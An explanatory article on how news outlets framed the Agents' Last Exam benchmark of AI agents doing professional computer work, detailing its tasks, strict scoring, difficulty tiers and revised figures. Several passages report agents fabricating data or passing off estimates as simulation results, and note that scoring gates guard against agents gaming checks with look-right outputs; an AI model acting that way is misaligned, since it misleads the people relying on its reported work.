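# How the press reported the Agents' Last Exam results as AI failing at jobs

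## What was tested and what was reported

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a test of how well AI systems do professional work on a computer. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley released it in June 2026, with tasks from 55 fields that include finance, law, manufacturing and film production. The best system fully completed about a quarter of the tasks. In July, two news sites, The College Fix and PYMNTS, reported that figure under headlines about AI falling short on real job tasks. PYMNTS also contrasted it with forecasts that AI would soon replace human workers.

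### One task, from request to result

ALE tests agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on a computer over many steps until it decides it is done. Many well-known AI tests instead give a language model questions and mark its answers. A sample task from the paper introducing ALE (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference.

The task comes from visual effects. The agent gets a written request and access to a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The machine has DaVinci Resolve, a professional video editor, along with a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a still image of how the finished shot should look. The agent has to start a project in Resolve, remove the green without cutting into the edges of the bird, put the bird over the right background, match the still, and export the result as a video file to a particular folder.

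A language model can't do this alone, because it only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, called a harness, sends the model a screenshot or the output of a command, carries out the click, keystroke or command the model specifies next, and sends back the result. The harness also condenses the session record when it grows too long for the model to take in. This loop runs until the agent stops or five hours have passed. A scoring program then checks the exported file against reference material that the agent never had access to. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses, and both started out as tools for programmers.

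Sun and colleagues describe an attempt at the bird clip by Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The agent worked in Resolve and exported a believable video of a bird over a sky, but it scored zero because the bird and background did not fit together the way the reference material required. They traced the error to how the agent understood the images it had to match, not just to how it handled the software. Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who helped build the test, told Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian, that the pass rate worried him less than the agents' habit of producing plausible answers that are subtly wrong. UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reprints his remarks.

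An ALE score applies to one model paired with one harness, since both affect the result. Opus 4.7, for instance, passed noticeably more tasks in Cursor, a competing harness, than in Claude Code. The choice of model still matters more, provided the harness is reasonably complete, as Sun and Han said in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). But "GPT-5.5 scored such and such" is shorthand that leaves out the harness.

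### Who built it, and for what

ALE is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. (Its makers do swap tasks in and out about every six months, so that nobody can train a system on the answers for long. The set is fixed for any one round of scores.)

"Agents' Last Exam" comes from Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, which Dawn Song, a computer science professor, directs with Christine Parlour of Berkeley's business school. Yiyou Sun, a researcher at the center, is the paper's first author, and Song is the last. Two employees of Snorkel AI, a company that builds data for training and testing AI systems, are on the organizing team, and Snorkel was one of three outside organizations that supplied money and credits. A fifteen-member advisory committee, mostly professors, helped recruit specialists in each field.

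Those specialists supplied the tasks. Sun and colleagues call them industry experts and count more than 250 of them in one place and more than 300 in another. The contributors' affiliations include Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and AstraZeneca, but most of the institutions listed are universities, so "industry" here includes many academics who do specialized computer work for a living.

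AI systems had beaten one celebrated benchmark after another, in games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, yet their effect on economic output looked small. Sun and colleagues started from this gap and argue that the tests are largely to blame, because researchers improve what they can measure and nobody was measuring long, economically valuable work in most professions. This is contestable, since slow adoption by companies would produce the same gap even with perfect tests. Their point about measurement has some support, though. In their talk, Sun and Han said that existing agent benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics, which they put at about 7% of the US job market. They also described how a popular benchmark shapes the field's work, as AI companies gather training data to do better on it, announce a record, and repeat the process.

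To spread the tasks more widely, the group began with the US government's 2018 classification of occupations, which has 867 detailed entries. The researchers used a small language model to screen a companion database of job descriptions for work that people do mainly on a computer and that can be checked objectively. After they merged variants of the same occupation, 117 occupation codes remained. They sorted these into 51 fields and added four newer fields missing from the classification. ALE is broad by the standards of AI benchmarks, but it still leaves out most occupations, so truck drivers and nurses, for example, can learn very little from it about the future of their jobs.

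Experts in those fields uploaded projects they had already finished, often after days or weeks of work. Engineers then turned each project into a task an agent could attempt on a virtual machine, and other experts reviewed it. Sun and colleagues wanted each task to be a whole piece of work that matches what professionals do with the software they use. Applying a color filter to a video was too small a task, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualified because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colors.

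Agents' Last Exam also requires results that a program can check. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" doesn't qualify, because there is no right answer to compare against. Rebuilding an existing game in different software does, because a script can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the maps and characters. This condition makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes it harder to draw conclusions about jobs from them, because much paid work has no reference file. Nobody can write a script to check whether an analyst was right to drop a project, or whether a designer talked a client out of a bad idea.

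By the time of the paper, the pool held 1,490 task instances. An instance is one runnable case, and several can share the same workflow with different input files. The group released about 150 instances and kept the rest private. The main results, including the figure of about a quarter, come from the released instances.

Agents' Last Exam gives "last" two meanings. An agent that passes would be ready for sustained professional work in the field, and the tasks lie at the limit of what current systems can reliably do. The name also borrows from Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert-level academic questions. The presenters told Snorkel AI's reading group that they somewhat regretted the name. They thought "Agent's First Exam" would have been better, because ALE was a first real attempt to test the workflows of experts and surely not the last.

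Passing every task would be fairly easy to interpret, at least on the authors' own terms, but passing a quarter of them could mean either that agents are bad at professional work or that they have begun to do a real share of it. Journalists received the result with no obvious guidance on which interpretation to report.

### From the paper to the July headlines

The July articles came at the end of a run of about seven weeks:

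- **June 3, 2026.** Sun and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before journals review them.
- **June 9 to 11.** The Berkeley group announced the results. Trade coverage began on June 10 with Franzen (2026), in *Surprise upset*, for the technology site VentureBeat.
- **June 19.** The UCLA Faculty Association's blog reprinted part of the Daily Californian's story. The web address of the original contains the words "AI giants score below 25", a month before The College Fix used the same threshold.
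- **June 30.** Snorkel AI published the talk by Sun and Han.
- **July 9.** OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model and reported a new, higher ALE score with it, which Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the center's newsletter, highlighted on July 15.
- **July 19.** The College Fix published its article, in the evening by US time.
- **July 24.** PYMNTS published its own.

Both July articles, then, reported a June result at a time when a newer one had been public for ten days or more.

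The two outlets have little in common. The College Fix is a US news site about higher education, run by the nonprofit Student Free Press Association, where veteran journalists work with student writers. *The College Fix Bias and Reliability*, by the news-rating company Ad Fontes Media, places it in the "Skews Right" category. PYMNTS is a trade site for people in payments, banking and financial technology. Its research arm publishes and sells its own surveys of those industries.

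The College Fix covers universities, so a Berkeley study of AI was an obvious story for it. Its article *‘Far from human level’* carried the headline "'Far from human level': AI models score below 25% on job tasks", with a credit to a UC Berkeley study at the end. Five days later, PYMNTS, which has readers who run finance departments and an obvious interest in a test of AI on office work, published *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

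### What it means to frame a result

Communication researchers call a headline writer's use of a figure like this one "framing". Most people in the field start from the definition that Robert Entman, then at Northwestern University, gave in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). He wrote that people who frame a subject "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and that their selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage. Selection is the choice of which facts to include. Salience is how prominent those facts are, and the headline is the most prominent part of an article.

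A frame in this sense can be fair, since every report of a long paper has to leave most of it out. It also need not originate with the journalist. De Vreese's *News framing* recounts that Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and it separates how frames emerge from how they interact with what an audience already believes. Articles and announcements about ALE are therefore good evidence of which frame a writer used, and sometimes of where the writer got it, but they are not evidence of what readers came to believe.

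Sun and colleagues reported results for dozens of configurations, including partial credit, costs and running times, and broke them down by difficulty. Both July headlines are based on a single number, the share of tasks that the best configuration fully passed. That is a natural number to pick for an exam.

The College Fix reported the score but put the words "far from human level" in front of it, which turns a percentage into a comparison with people. PYMNTS subtracted the passes from the total and led with the failures. Its arithmetic is correct, because about three in four tasks fail if about one in four passes. But an editor could have used the same figure to write that AI agents now complete a quarter of the projects that experts set them, some of which had taken those experts weeks. That headline would be just as accurate about the score, and most people would take it as news of AI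 succeeding.

The framing also determined which question each article used the results to answer. In June, Franzen focused on which company had the better system, under a headline about GPT-5.5 beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an upset. The low pass rate didn't undermine that story, because one system still ranked first. The College Fix asked how AI compares with human professionals. PYMNTS asked whether a prediction had come true, and its article's one-line description begins "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now".

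## How the exam turns finished work into a pass rate

Both July headlines are based on ALE's full-pass rate, which gives no credit for an output that misses even one requirement, so a nearly correct output counts the same as an empty folder. The meaning of "about a quarter" therefore depends heavily on how strict the requirements are and which tasks are included. Specialists and engineers decide most of this before any agent starts work.

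### From an old project to a runnable task

The web form for submitting a past project asks for a description of the job, the input files, the software, the expected output and a way to score it, and AI tools on the site help the expert fill in whatever is missing. Reviewers reply the way an academic conference would, with verdicts running from "major revision" to "strong accept". (The scale has no "reject". The presenters told Snorkel AI's reading group that they had relabeled it as a major revision, because contributors feel better about that.)

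Engineers then write the scoring script and try the task out. The script turns a professional's sense of good work into a list of file names, tolerances and conditions, and some of that judgment can be lost. For example, a script will usually reject a good file with the wrong name, even though most clients would accept it. If the engineers find a gap, the task goes back to the expert. Before admitting the task, a committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the agent gets enough information to reach it, and that the scoring limits are neither impossible nor too lax.

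Sun and colleagues count 1,490 task instances, of which 960 were outside submissions and 530 were commissioned by the group. They also list 323 instances that had yet to clear the final check, so more than a fifth of the roughly 1,500 tasks cited in descriptions of ALE were unfinished.

### Five hours on a virtual machine

A finished task is a small program that specifies the job and the hardware it needs, prepares the virtual machine by copying in the files and opening the software, and scores what the agent leaves behind. The usual machine has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, which makes it about as powerful as an ordinary laptop. Tasks that involve heavy rendering or simulation get a graphics card.

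The agent can type commands, write code, search the web, or use the mouse and keyboard through a set of 14 desktop tools. ALE doesn't score the method. On some biology tasks, agents passed by reading the underlying files directly instead of opening the 3D brain viewer that a person would use. But the agent has to put its results in one particular folder, the only one the script checks.

When the five hours run out, the script scores whatever is in the folder. Only 3.8% of runs reached this limit, and even on the hardest tasks the share was 6.4%. Nearly all the failures came from agents that stopped earlier, so the time limit isn't the main reason for the low pass rate.

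### How the script arrives at a score

The script scores each output from 0 to 1, by a method that depends on the type of output. For a cybersecurity puzzle, it checks a short string against the right answer. For a financial table, it compares each figure with a reference and allows a small tolerance. For a 3D part, it measures the distance between two surfaces. Ordinary code alone scores 93.2% of the released task workflows. For the remaining 6.8%, mostly creative work such as rendered scenes, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the output, and code turns the answers into a score.

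Sun and colleagues call the most common scoring pattern "gate-and-score". The script first checks one or more conditions, called gates. An output that fails any gate scores 0, however good the rest of the work is. Only an output that passes every gate receives a score for quality.

Their main example comes from manufacturing, where the agent has to write the instructions that steer a cutting machine. The gate is a simulation in which the cutter must not collide with anything or gouge the part. If it doesn't, the script samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and compares them with the reference part:

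$$\text{score} = 0.70 \cdot f_{0.3} + 0.30 \cdot f_{2.0}$$

Here $f_{0.3}$ is the fraction of points within 0.3 mm of the reference, and $f_{2.0}$ is the fraction within 2 mm. Suppose 90% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm. The score is 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93. That is a very good part by this measure, but it is not a full pass, because the formula gives full credit only when every sampled point is within 0.3 mm. If the cutter had hit something, the same part would have scored 0.

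But an agent can earn full credit without matching the expert's file exactly. A cutter can take many good paths, so the script checks the constraints and the final shape. For numerical answers, the expert sets a range, and anything inside it earns full credit. Some tasks also give partial credit for milestones, such as downloading the right input file, even if everything after that goes wrong.

### A mold simulation and an orchestral score

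The paper describes several attempts in detail, all by Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Two of them failed in very different ways.

The first is a simulation of plastic flowing into a mold, which engineers run before they commit to making the mold. The agent gets a project in the simulation program Moldex3D, a file of process settings, and an empty results template. It has to apply the settings, simulate how the plastic fills the mold, packs, cools and warps, and enter the resulting pressures, forces, times, volume and weight in the template.

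To pass the gate here, the results file only has to exist, be readable and contain some values. The script then compares each number with the value from a hidden reference simulation and accepts it if the two differ by no more than 1%. The agent scored 0.476. It reached the right setup in Moldex3D and delivered the file, but it didn't reliably take its numbers from a completed simulation, and some were estimates.

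That is not a pass, and it's hard to argue that it should be. An engineer who received this file would have a mix of usable and unusable numbers and, unless the agent had marked its estimates, no way to tell them apart. The engineer would have to run the simulation again, which is most of the job. So a score of 0.476 doesn't mean that the agent saved anyone 48% of the work. (The presenters told Snorkel AI's reading group that no agent scored above 10% on the manufacturing tasks. That doesn't fit this attempt, unless they meant an average over several tasks.)

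In the second attempt, the agent has to transcribe an orchestral piece from a recording and a brief that specifies the piece, the tempo and 27 instruments. It has to use the notation program Dorico to produce a PDF of the score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes so that software can play them), and a screenshot of the finished score in the program. The result is 0 if any of the three is missing. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the layout for 10% each.

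The agent found a matching Dorico project and exported the MIDI file. Sun and colleagues could not confirm the PDF or the screenshot, so the attempt scored 0 before the script compared any notes. The 0 therefore doesn't measure the quality of the music. Missing sheet music is a serious fault in a transcription job, but a musician has no use for the screenshot. It is required as evidence that the agent worked in the notation program, and under these rules its absence alone would have reduced an otherwise perfect transcription to 0.

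The other three printed attempts are the bird clip (which scored 0), a character animation (0.43), and a set of decisions about chest X-rays (0.33). The animation had the required files and real movement, but it lasted about 4 seconds, while the reference lasted 13.6 seconds. Together, the five printed attempts have a full-pass rate of 0% and a mean score of 25 out of 100.

### Full passes and partial credit

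ALE reports both measures separately for three difficulty tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete. Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks meant to cover every field. Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks.

The paper describes the easiest and hardest tiers by how well agents do on them. According to Snorkel AI's launch page for ALE, the organizers run leading agents on the tasks before release to calibrate difficulty. A pass rate near zero on Last-Exam is therefore partly a result of selection, since a task that most agents could pass would probably have ended up in another tier.

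These are results from the current version of the paper. Each cell gives the full-pass rate and then the mean score out of 100.

| Configuration | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% / 64.7 | 22.7% / 36.0 | 0% / 11.2 | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% / 67.4 | 23.6% / 41.1 | 2.6% / 12.8 | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% / 63.4 | 20.9% / 34.1 | 0% / 5.2 | 22.0% |
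| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 29.9% / 61.2 | 20.0% / 37.6 | 2.6% / 11.4 | 20.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 20.9% / 54.3 | 12.7% / 29.1 | 0% / 10.0 | 13.2% |
| OpenClaw, Grok 4.3 | 6.7% / 24.4 | 3.6% / 12.9 | 0% / 2.3 | 4.3% |

OpenClaw is a harness for a personal AI assistant, and ALE-Claw is a stripped-down version of it that the Berkeley group wrote for the benchmark. An entry of 2.6% in the Last-Exam column means the agent passed one of 38 tasks.

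The overall figure of 24.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5 is the "about a quarter" of the coverage. The table has no overall mean score to put beside it, but the tier results give a good estimate. Weighting each tier's mean by its number of tasks gives:

$$\frac{67 \times 64.7 + 55 \times 36.0 + 38 \times 11.2}{160} \approx 42$$

This is approximate because the tiers overlap. They add up to 160 tasks, but the public set has only 150 or 152 (the paper gives both counts), so the calculation counts some tasks twice. The error seems small. For ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5, the same arithmetic gives 45.4, and Sun and colleagues report 45.8. Snorkel AI's launch page also listed Codex with GPT-5.5 at 43.0 on June 9, when its pass rate was 25.0%.

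The same run can be reported as "the best agent passes 24% of tasks" or "the best agent scores about 42 out of 100". The second sounds better, but most of those 42 points come from tasks the agent passed. Each pass earns full marks, so passing 24% of the tasks contributes 24 points. The other 18 points come from the 76% of tasks it failed, where it averaged about 24 out of 100, so on average the failures weren't near misses.

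By the same arithmetic, the average score was about 43 for a failed Near-Term task, about 17 for a failed Full-Spectrum task, and 11 for a Last-Exam task. Claims that agents do much of the work even when they fail therefore have some support on the easier Near-Term tasks but very little on the others. Even the average of 43 could come from many half-finished outputs or from a mix of nearly perfect ones and zeros.

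Partial credit also changes the ranking. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 has a higher mean score than Codex with the same model, though it passed slightly fewer tasks. The differences at the top are small. In a set of about 150 tasks, each task accounts for about two thirds of a percentage point of the pass rate, so Codex with GPT-5.5 leads Claude Code with Fable 5 by about three tasks.

Other benchmarks show the same gap between pass rate and partial score, and it is often wider. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, and its best system fully completed 20.6% of them with a partial score of 54.8%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32.0% of the 25 tasks it attempted, with an average rubric score of 78.4. A pass there requires reaching a cutoff, not full marks. A low pass rate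 alone therefore gives little indication of how far the failed attempts fell short. On ALE they fell well short, but only the partial score shows this.

An overall average also hides large differences between fields. Sun and colleagues averaged the results of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 over several harnesses. Both models had mean scores of roughly 55 to 85 in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, about 50 to 55 in business and legal tasks, and below 25 in education.

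### A quarter of which tasks?

The public set behind these results is about a tenth of the full pool. Cost is one reason to use a smaller set. An attempt by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average and can take hours, and the paper compares dozens of configurations. How well the public set represents the rest of the pool is a separate question.

Sun and colleagues tested this by also running one configuration, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on the full pool. It passed a larger share of tasks there than on the public set. They explain that the public set includes the entire Last-Exam tier, whereas the private tasks are more often Near-Term ones. The 38 Last-Exam tasks make up a quarter of the public set and would be less than 3% of the full pool.

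They then compared pass rates in each group of fields and found a correlation of 0.89 between the public set and the pool, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They conclude that the public set "faithfully reflects full-pool difficulty across domains". That holds for the ranking of fields, since hard fields in the public set also tend to be hard in the pool, but not for the pass rates themselves. If every group of fields had a pass rate ten points higher in the pool, the correlation would be 1, but the public set would still understate agents' pass rates by ten points.

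The mix of tasks affects the pass rate about as much as the differences between leading agents do. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the tasks in the Last-Exam tier, and without that tier its pass rate would be about 31%. A larger share of easy tasks would push the rate toward 38%.

"AI agents fail three out of four real job tasks" is true of ALE's tasks, but none of these rates is an estimate for job tasks in general. A pollster makes an estimate by sampling a population, whereas ALE's pool consists of projects that experts chose to submit or that the group commissioned, and its public set is a deliberately difficult selection from that pool. Even the coverage of fields is a little uncertain. The paper says that the Full-Spectrum tier includes all 55 fields, while Berkeley RDI's newsletter, in a comparison with other benchmarks, put ALE's tasks in 40 of the 55.

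### Why agents failed

Sun and colleagues also looked at what went wrong when Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed. They had OpenAI's Codex, another AI system, review the records of each failed run and write a report with evidence for every claim. To save money, they told it not to read the full transcript. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then sorted the reports into categories.

Errors of approach were the largest group, at 47%. In these cases the agent chose the wrong strategy (30%) or stopped before producing everything (17%). Errors of understanding made up 31%, split between gaps in specialist knowledge (25%) and invented data or results (6%). The other 22% were errors of execution, made up of output in the wrong format or place (10%), programming and calculation mistakes (8%), and trouble with graphical software (4%). The breakdown leaves out runs that hit the time limit.

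In the main text, Sun and colleagues add errors of approach to errors of understanding, get roughly three quarters of the failures, and conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than the ability to carry out the work. The definitions in their appendix don't support this. They define an error of approach as one in which the agent "understood the domain but chose the wrong plan", and count a wrong strategy as an error of approach only if ignorance of the field doesn't explain it. By those definitions, missing specialist knowledge accounts for 25% of the failures.

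If anything, the sorting probably exaggerated that share. GPT-4o was instructed to file a mistake under missing knowledge if a domain expert would have avoided it. An expert would avoid most mistakes, including many that don't involve expertise, like forgetting to export a file.

The appendix suggests that this agent failed more often at planning and finishing a job than at knowing the field. In the mold-flow attempt, for example, it knew which program to use and how to set up the simulation, but it didn't wait for proper results. This is thin evidence for a general claim about AI at work, because it covers only one configuration, which passed just 13.2% of the tasks, and AI models both wrote the reports and did the classification. The leading configurations may fail for other reasons.

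### Is the scoring too strict?

One criticism of gates is that they undercount useful work. A person can often fix a nearly finished video or spreadsheet in a few minutes, but if it fails a gate, the script gives it a 0, the same as an empty folder. This lowers the mean score as well as the pass rate, because the mean score includes partial credit for incomplete work only when the output passes the gates.

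Sun and colleagues explain that without gates, agents can collect points for outputs that only look right. In one task, the agent must simplify a detailed 3D model. It could hand back the original, which would match the required shape perfectly, so one of the scoring questions is whether the agent reduced the detail. Some gates also match professional judgment. For example, a machining program that crashes the cutter is worthless, however accurate the part would have been. The screenshot requirement in the transcription task is harder to justify on those grounds, because its purpose is to protect the benchmark rather than the customer.

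Agents' Last Exam gives three reasons for preferring code to AI judges, though a judge might be more forgiving of a misnamed file. A judge model changes from one release to the next, which could alter the ranking without anyone noticing. Asking a judge in general terms whether a result looks right is too vague to separate nearly correct work from correct work. Anyone who has the output and the reference can rerun a script for free and get the same score.

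Scripts make mistakes too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. The checker had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. One agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. The checker for OSWorld, a test of desktop work, wrongly rejected 8 of 57 attempts, while the one for the office benchmark WorkArena made no detectable mistake in 24.

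Dong and colleagues didn't audit ALE, and its expert review may well catch more of these problems, but their figure gives an idea of the size of the effect. If ALE's scripts had wrongly rejected 10.7% of the outputs they failed, the true pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 would be about 32% instead of 24%. The agent would still have failed about two thirds of the tasks. Their audit looked only at failures, so it didn't measure how often scripts accept bad work. Correcting for those errors would lower the pass rate.

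ALE's failure analysis points to a similar limit. Wrong format or location accounted for 10% of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Even if all of those outputs were otherwise perfect, accepting them would have raised the configuration's pass rate from 13% to about 22%. Strict file rules probably caused some failures, but they can't account for most of them.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale Labs name ALE among the benchmarks that rely on such checks. They warn that grading errors matter more once people treat a score as a sign that an agent is ready for real use. An employer judging that readiness would want to know how long a professional needs to repair a failed output, and whether that takes less time than doing the job from scratch. ALE measures neither, and it has no scores for people working under the same rules. Its pass rate measures how often an agent working without help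 delivered something that met every condition in the script.

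## How the researchers announced the results and revised the figures

Most of the "not ready for jobs" story came from the researchers. About a week after the paper appeared, members of the Berkeley group compared the results with a forecast about jobs, and agents with humans, and concluded that agents weren't ready to do a job. The group revised its figures after the first version of the paper, so by July several numbers for the same result were circulating.

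### The announcements of June 9 and 11

Yiyou Sun announced the benchmark in a post on June 9. He quoted a forecast that AI agents will outperform humans at almost all jobs by 2026–2027, and wrote that the group had built the exam to test that forecast. Snorkel AI made the same argument in nearly the same words on its launch page that day, and called the results "a reality check". PYMNTS made the contrast between forecast and score the subject of its July article, but that contrast had been part of the announcement from the first day.

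Sun used the forecast more cautiously later in the month. In the talk that Snorkel AI published on June 30, he credited "Anthropic's chief" with the prediction that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, a later date than the one in the announcement. He added that expectations had shifted whether or not one trusts that timeline. He used the forecast as a reason to build a better test and didn't present the score as evidence for or against it. A score from June 2026 can't refute a prediction about 2027 or 2028 and can only show how much agents would have to improve by then.

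Snorkel AI wrote on the launch page that ALE measures task completion and is "not a direct labor-market forecast", a caveat missing from the posts' most quotable lines. This is hard to reconcile with building the exam to test a forecast about jobs, unless the forecast concerns only what agents can do. In that case, a pass rate is relevant evidence, because an agent that fails most professional tasks doesn't outperform professionals. How many workers employers will replace also depends on prices, regulation and how companies organize work, none of which ALE measures. The caveat comes after the forecast and the pass rates, where a hurried reader could easily miss it.

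Dawn Song followed with a thread on June 11. She wrote that agents solve "a meaningful fraction" of professional tasks but are far from human level on the hardest ones, and that agents are now useful but not job-ready. The College Fix quotes a Berkeley text with nearly the same wording: "Today's agents can solve a meaningful fraction of professional tasks." The next sentence, which begins with "However", is about the hardest tasks. So the phrase "far from human level" in the College Fix headline came from Berkeley, where it described agents' performance only on the hardest tasks.

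Song's thread described the agents' results more favorably than the paper did. Sun and colleagues write in their conclusion that leading agents "clear only a small fraction today". That phrase and the first line of the thread both describe roughly a quarter of the tasks, and neither is wrong, but someone who read only the conclusion would expect a worse result than someone who read only the thread's first line.

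The announcement made a stronger claim about the hardest tasks than the paper did. The paper's abstract describes the hardest tier as "far from saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart, so the phrase means only that scores still have plenty of room to rise. The announcement's phrase, "far from human level", compares the systems with people, but the group had not given the exam to any people.

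The comparison has some basis. According to Sun and colleagues, every task comes from a real project that a practitioner completed, so at least one person could do each of them. But many of those practitioners had days or weeks, while an agent gets five hours. The practitioner's finished work is also the reference, so the practitioner would get full marks almost by definition. Another professional given the same brief could miss a tolerance or leave out a required screenshot. Professionals would very probably beat the agents on the hardest tier, where the agents pass almost nothing, but nobody has measured by how much.

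"Job-ready" is vaguer still. Berkeley RDI wrote in its July 15 newsletter that an agent that passes these exams "can actually do the job". Sun told the reading group that he wouldn't mind agents saturating the benchmark, because that would mean they could do the work. These statements place readiness at the top of the scale and leave the middle undefined. An agent that passed 60% of the tasks would not be job-ready by this standard, although many companies would reorganize their work around it. "Job-ready agents aren't here" is also a safe statement by this standard as long as scores stay well short of the maximum.

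The researchers had reasons to stress how far agents were from passing. A benchmark is most useful to AI companies while their systems do badly on it, and the group was still recruiting. On its launch page, Snorkel AI offered contributors co-authorship and a share of a funding pool of more than $100,000, and told them that nobody was close to passing and "the exam is still open". In July, the Berkeley newsletter invited experts to help expand the pool from 1,500 tasks to 5,000 by the end of 2026. These incentives don't make the scores less accurate, since scripts produced them, but they help explain why the announcements emphasized the hardest tier so heavily. That tier is about a quarter of the public set and is where agents score lowest.

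### What the paper argues about jobs

Sun's post includes a forecast of what agents will soon be able to do, but the paper's thesis is about what researchers have failed to measure. Sun and colleagues call the gap between benchmark scores and economic effect "largely an evaluation problem".

The results don't fit the thesis well. If the best agent fails three quarters of a set of professional tasks, a simpler explanation for the small effect on the economy is that agents can't yet do most of the work. Better measurement would reveal that problem, but poor measurement wouldn't have caused it. Sun's reply, "we optimize what we measure", would mean that agents are bad at designing molds partly because no popular benchmark tested that skill and AI companies collected training data for other tasks.

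That reply is plausible. If it is right, scores on ALE should rise quickly once AI companies start competing on it. Sun and colleagues expect this too. In a section on broader impact, they write that agents pass only a small fraction of the tasks now, but that advances in data and training "in response to more sophisticated benchmarks" will probably make them more capable.

In the same section, Sun and colleagues warn that agents could disrupt employment, above all in the junior positions that people take after a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. They compare this with what the automation of physical labor did to blue-collar work. They hope ALE can give policymakers, educators, employers and workers early signals of such changes, in time to create new roles for the people displaced.

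This differs sharply from the line under the PYMNTS headline, "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now". Agents' Last Exam treats its result as compatible with serious disruption of office work, but gives no date for it and no estimate of how many jobs are at risk. The paragraph also reads like the general statement of social consequences that many AI papers include. ALE's data don't support the point about entry-level workers in particular, because the tasks came from experienced specialists and the scores aren't broken down by seniority.

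Journalists may never have seen the warning, because the first version of the paper had no impact section. The group added it in a later version. A reporter working from the June paper and the announcements would have found the forecast, the "reality check" and the comparison with humans, but nothing about displaced graduates.

### How the figures changed

The paper is now in its third version, dated October 12, 2026. The first version, from early June, had different tiers and scores. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's launch page, which came between these two versions, gives the results as of June 9.

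The changes are easier to follow as numbers of tasks than as percentages. In the first version, Sun and colleagues reported 149 tasks: 59 Near-Term, 55 Full-Spectrum and 35 Last-Exam. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 26.2% of all tasks (39) and 8.6% of the Last-Exam tier (3). PYMNTS later quoted its pass rate on Near-Term, the easiest tier, as 42.4%, which matches 25 of 59. That leaves 11 passes in the Full-Spectrum tier.

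| | First version, early June | Leaderboard, June 9 | Version of October 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, overall | 26.2% (39 of 149) | 25.0% (38 of 152) | 24.0% (36.5 of 152) |
| Near-Term | 42.4% (25 of 59) | not listed | 38.1% (25.5 of 67) |
| Full-Spectrum | 20.0% (11 of 55) | not listed | 22.7% (12.5 of 55) |
| Last-Exam | 8.6% (3 of 35) | not listed | 0% (0 of 38) |
| Average of all configurations on Last-Exam | 2.6% | not listed | below 1% |

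The last column includes half tasks because the group ran some configurations more than once, and a task that an agent passes in one of two runs would count as half. The October tiers overlap, so their passes add up to slightly more than the overall count.

The overall result changed little. Codex's passes fell from 39 to 36.5, and "about a quarter" is a fair description of its pass rate in every version. If it had kept all 39 passes, the three extra tasks would have lowered its rate by only half a point, to 25.7%.

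The last part of the decline, from 25.0% to 24.0%, is probably because the group ran Codex again under settings that made it work longer. Between the June 9 leaderboard and the October paper, Codex's running time rose from about 81 hours to 390, and its token count (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) rose from about 580 million to nearly 1.7 billion. The other nine configurations on the leaderboard have exactly the same overall pass rates in the paper, and their running times and token counts are close to the old ones. Codex's drop amounts to one and a half tasks, which is well within what chance could produce.

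### Why the hardest-tier figures fell

The change on the Last-Exam tier looks much more dramatic, but it involves very few tasks. The best result went from 8.6% to 2.6%, Codex went from 8.6% to zero, and the average fell by more than half. Codex lost three passes, and the old average of 2.6% meant that a typical configuration passed slightly less than one task out of 35.

The average fell by at least 1.6 points, which is more than bad luck in the new Codex runs can explain. The October paper's main group of results has 15 configurations, and three fewer passes for one of them would lower an average over all 15 by about 0.6 points. Other configurations must have lost passes on this tier too, which suggests that the tier itself changed.

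The tier sizes are evidence of such a change. Near-Term grew from 59 tasks to 67 and Last-Exam from 35 to 38, but the whole set grew by only 3, so the group must have moved some tasks between tiers or placed some in a second tier. Sun and colleagues now describe Last-Exam as workflows "on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate", so they may well have moved out tasks that several agents had passed. That would lower those agents' scores on the tier even if their work was no worse.

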